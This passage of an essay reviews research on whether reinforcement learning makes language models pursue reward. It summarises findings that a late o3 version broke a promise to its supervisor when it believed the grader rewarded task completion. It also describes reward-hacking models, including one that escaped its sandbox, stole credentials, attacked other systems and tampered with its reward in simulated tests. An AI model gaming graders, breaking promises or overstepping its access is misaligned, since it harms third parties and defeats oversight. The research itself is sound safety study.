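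AIXI combines prediction and reward differently, by predicting what each action would lead to before choosing one. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the usual method for language models treats the pretrained predictor as little more than a starting point for the policy. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to do more of what earned reward in the past, much as animals learn in Edward Thorndike's late nineteenth-century account. This works well if the world stays the same. But a shopkeeper who won customers last month by cutting prices may cut them again, even though her rival has learned the same lesson and is about to undercut her. She can do better if she predicts her rival's response.

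A language model might still have learned to look ahead in this way without a built-in planner. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question to what extent models do this after reinforcement learning. The success of these systems therefore shows that prediction and reward are very effective for training a mind. It is much weaker evidence about how the trained models work, because nobody has shown that they choose actions as AIXI does.

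### Results beyond human experts

Some of the results in Genewein and colleagues' report would have been major achievements for any human expert. AI systems proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. An AI system also proposed a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. A single batch of work produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs. AI also translated Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

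We can recognise these successes without a new concept of intelligence, because we can check whether a proof is valid or a translated program works. Legg and Hutter's proposal to measure intelligence by performance across many tasks remains sensible up to this level.

The same systems have uneven abilities. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long texts and robust planning as clear weaknesses, and say that AI progress may be uneven too. An uneven system can still be given a score averaged over many tasks, but the average hides where it is strong and where it is weak. Two systems could have the same average even if one is excellent at mathematics but retains nothing from one day to the next, while the other is mediocre at mathematics but learns from every mistake.

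### Whether reward becomes the aim

Turner argued in 2022 that training with reward need not produce a mind that wants reward, using the example of a robot trained to put rubbish in the bin. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes a description, based on Turner's essay, of a rule the robot might learn. If its classifier detects rubbish near the centre of its view, the robot grabs it, and the rule makes no reference to reward. In one experiment, an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that, during training, always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. It learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

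Which computations training favors depends on how common they were at the start as well as how much reward they lead to. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this to Bayes' rule, with a computation's initial influence as the prior. A tendency to reason about the grader might start out very rare, but it can help with almost any task.

Reward-seeking gains a larger advantage as training tasks become more varied. If a model practises on 1,000 tasks split evenly among 10 kinds, a habit that suits one kind can earn reward on 100 of them. If every task is different, the habit can earn reward on only one. Working out what the grader rewards can succeed on all 1,000 in both cases. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking win however rare it was at first. In the model, each tenfold cut in reward-seeking's initial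 probability raises the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

It is hard to tell from a training run alone why a trait has spread. Flattering answers may become more common because the grader rewards flattery, or because they happen to be better in other ways. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition to describe these selection pressures quantitatively. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Van der Weij and his co-authors tested the framework on several training methods and models. If the prediction holds for the largest models, Turner's argument will be most reliable for systems with narrow training, like his robot,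 and least reliable for the general systems that this dispute is about.

### A test with opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

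Højmark and colleagues had to change what the models believed about their grader. Telling a model what the grader wants is unreliable, because the model may not believe the claim or may realise that it is in a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style that users were supposed to prefer. The researchers instead trained the models further on invented memos, news articles, textbooks and other documents. About 4,600 documents described each party's preference, so a model that learned about two parties trained on about 9,200. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, explains that the documents never described how AI models behaved, because a model might have copied the behaviour.

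One copy of a model learned, for instance, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. The basic measure is:

Grader gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double quotes when the grader prefers single ones)

A model with a general tendency to use double quotes might use them 80% of the time in both copies, which gives a gap of zero. Rates of 80% and 30% give a gap of 50 percentage points in the grader's favour, while rates of 30% and 80% mean the model is following the leadership. For their main comparison, Højmark and colleagues converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction. On that scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts the same as one from 90% to 96%.

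To check the method, they trained three other models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time. They then applied it to o3 with three matters of coding style and 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, by amounts that varied by task. When the documents set users, the leadership and a fictional EU law against one another, the gaps changed much less. Reinforcement learning had therefore made o3 more responsive specifically to the grader, not to authority in general.

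The researchers also tested honesty, because quotation marks are harmless. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then got a task it could not finish without that tool. In one version of the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. The other version reversed this. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per case.

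| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted tasks finished changed very little. When it learned that the grader wanted honesty, it kept its promise nearly every time. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded for.

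Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward, which is called reward hacking. One of these, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A reward-hacking version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned the behaviour only weakly.

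These results count against a strong reading of Turner's argument, on which reward only shapes habits and never becomes something the model pursues, but they don't show that reward-seeking is inevitable. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. That could be because the models, their training or the details of the test differed, and a single failed replication can't show which.

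### Reward as a means or an end

A model that follows its grader may pursue the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means of protecting another goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change it. Both motives produce the same behaviour while the model is being graded, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both in their definition.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect a model to seek approval for its own sake rather than to serve a hidden long-term goal. A model with a hidden goal needs extra reasoning to decide when approval stops serving that goal, and if training never uses that reasoning, it may disappear. This is plausible, but a capable model might need so little extra reasoning that training would hardly affect that reasoning.

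In an experiment at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues produced a much more extreme reward-seeker by training a large model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*). The model, which they call Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never made unauthorised attacks.

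Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved where there was no clear grader, or no reward to gain by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the task in hand. It would attack strangers for a higher score, but it pursued reward only within a single task. AIXI, the ideal agent, maximises its total reward over its whole life, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off if that would end its rewards.

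Models' internal representations also provide some evidence. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from other environments, and that this distinction became stronger during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Information about the grader therefore affected what the model did, even when its written reasoning did not mention one. But a model can use information about something to earn reward without that thing being its ultimate goal.

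### Sutton's and Goertzel's doubts

Richard Sutton and Goertzel both doubt that language models will lead to much greater intelligence, for nearly opposite reasons. Sutton objects to learning mainly from human data, as he and Silver explained in 2025, and wants systems to get more reward from the results of their own actions. Goertzel wrote in his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that language models lack the cognitive architecture that human-level AI needs, and that scaling them up will not provide it. He wants to move away from systems built around narrow rewards, and he counts predicting the next token as one of these. His own project, Hyperon, is meant to be capable of self-understanding and deep reflection.

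Goertzel also told Fast Company that the industry was wasting resources by "betting everything on copying GPT". But he expected some combination of technologies to produce human-level AI by about 2029, possibly a little sooner.

The recent proofs show that systems built on language models can find results that people didn't already know. But these systems also learned from reward, which Sutton thought was missing, so their success fits his view about as well as it fits the view that text is enough. It fits Goertzel's view less well, because these systems can do a growing range of difficult work without the architecture he recommends. He can point to their weaknesses in continual learning and planning, but whether those are signs of a missing architecture depends on whether more of the same training removes them.

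### From somewhat above human level to far above it

Developers chose, trained and graded all these systems by prediction and reward. The systems have made the most striking progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. If prediction and reward describe some kinds of intelligence badly, this method would be unlikely to produce them and these tests would be unlikely to detect them. The results are therefore good evidence that prediction and reward can build minds somewhat above human level, but they can't settle which concepts would best describe minds far above it.

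The standard that shapes a mind may also explain little about what the mind later does. Reproductive success explains why people have brains that can do mathematics, but not why a particular proof works or why someone spent ten years looking for it.

Future systems may not come from the same method. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computation and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AIs, and AI that improves AI. New algorithms could differ sharply from today's pretraining. A large group of AIs could become superintelligent without any single training signal having shaped the group as a whole, although prediction and reward might have shaped each member.

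Genewein and colleagues also discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that machines might come to think in unfamiliar terms. People can think about far more than they can say, and Lawrence believes that this bottleneck forces them to build compact models of the world and of one another. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of data may not need such models, and may form very different ones or none. Today's models have learned many human abstractions from human text, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that will be enough to keep machines thinking in terms familiar to people.
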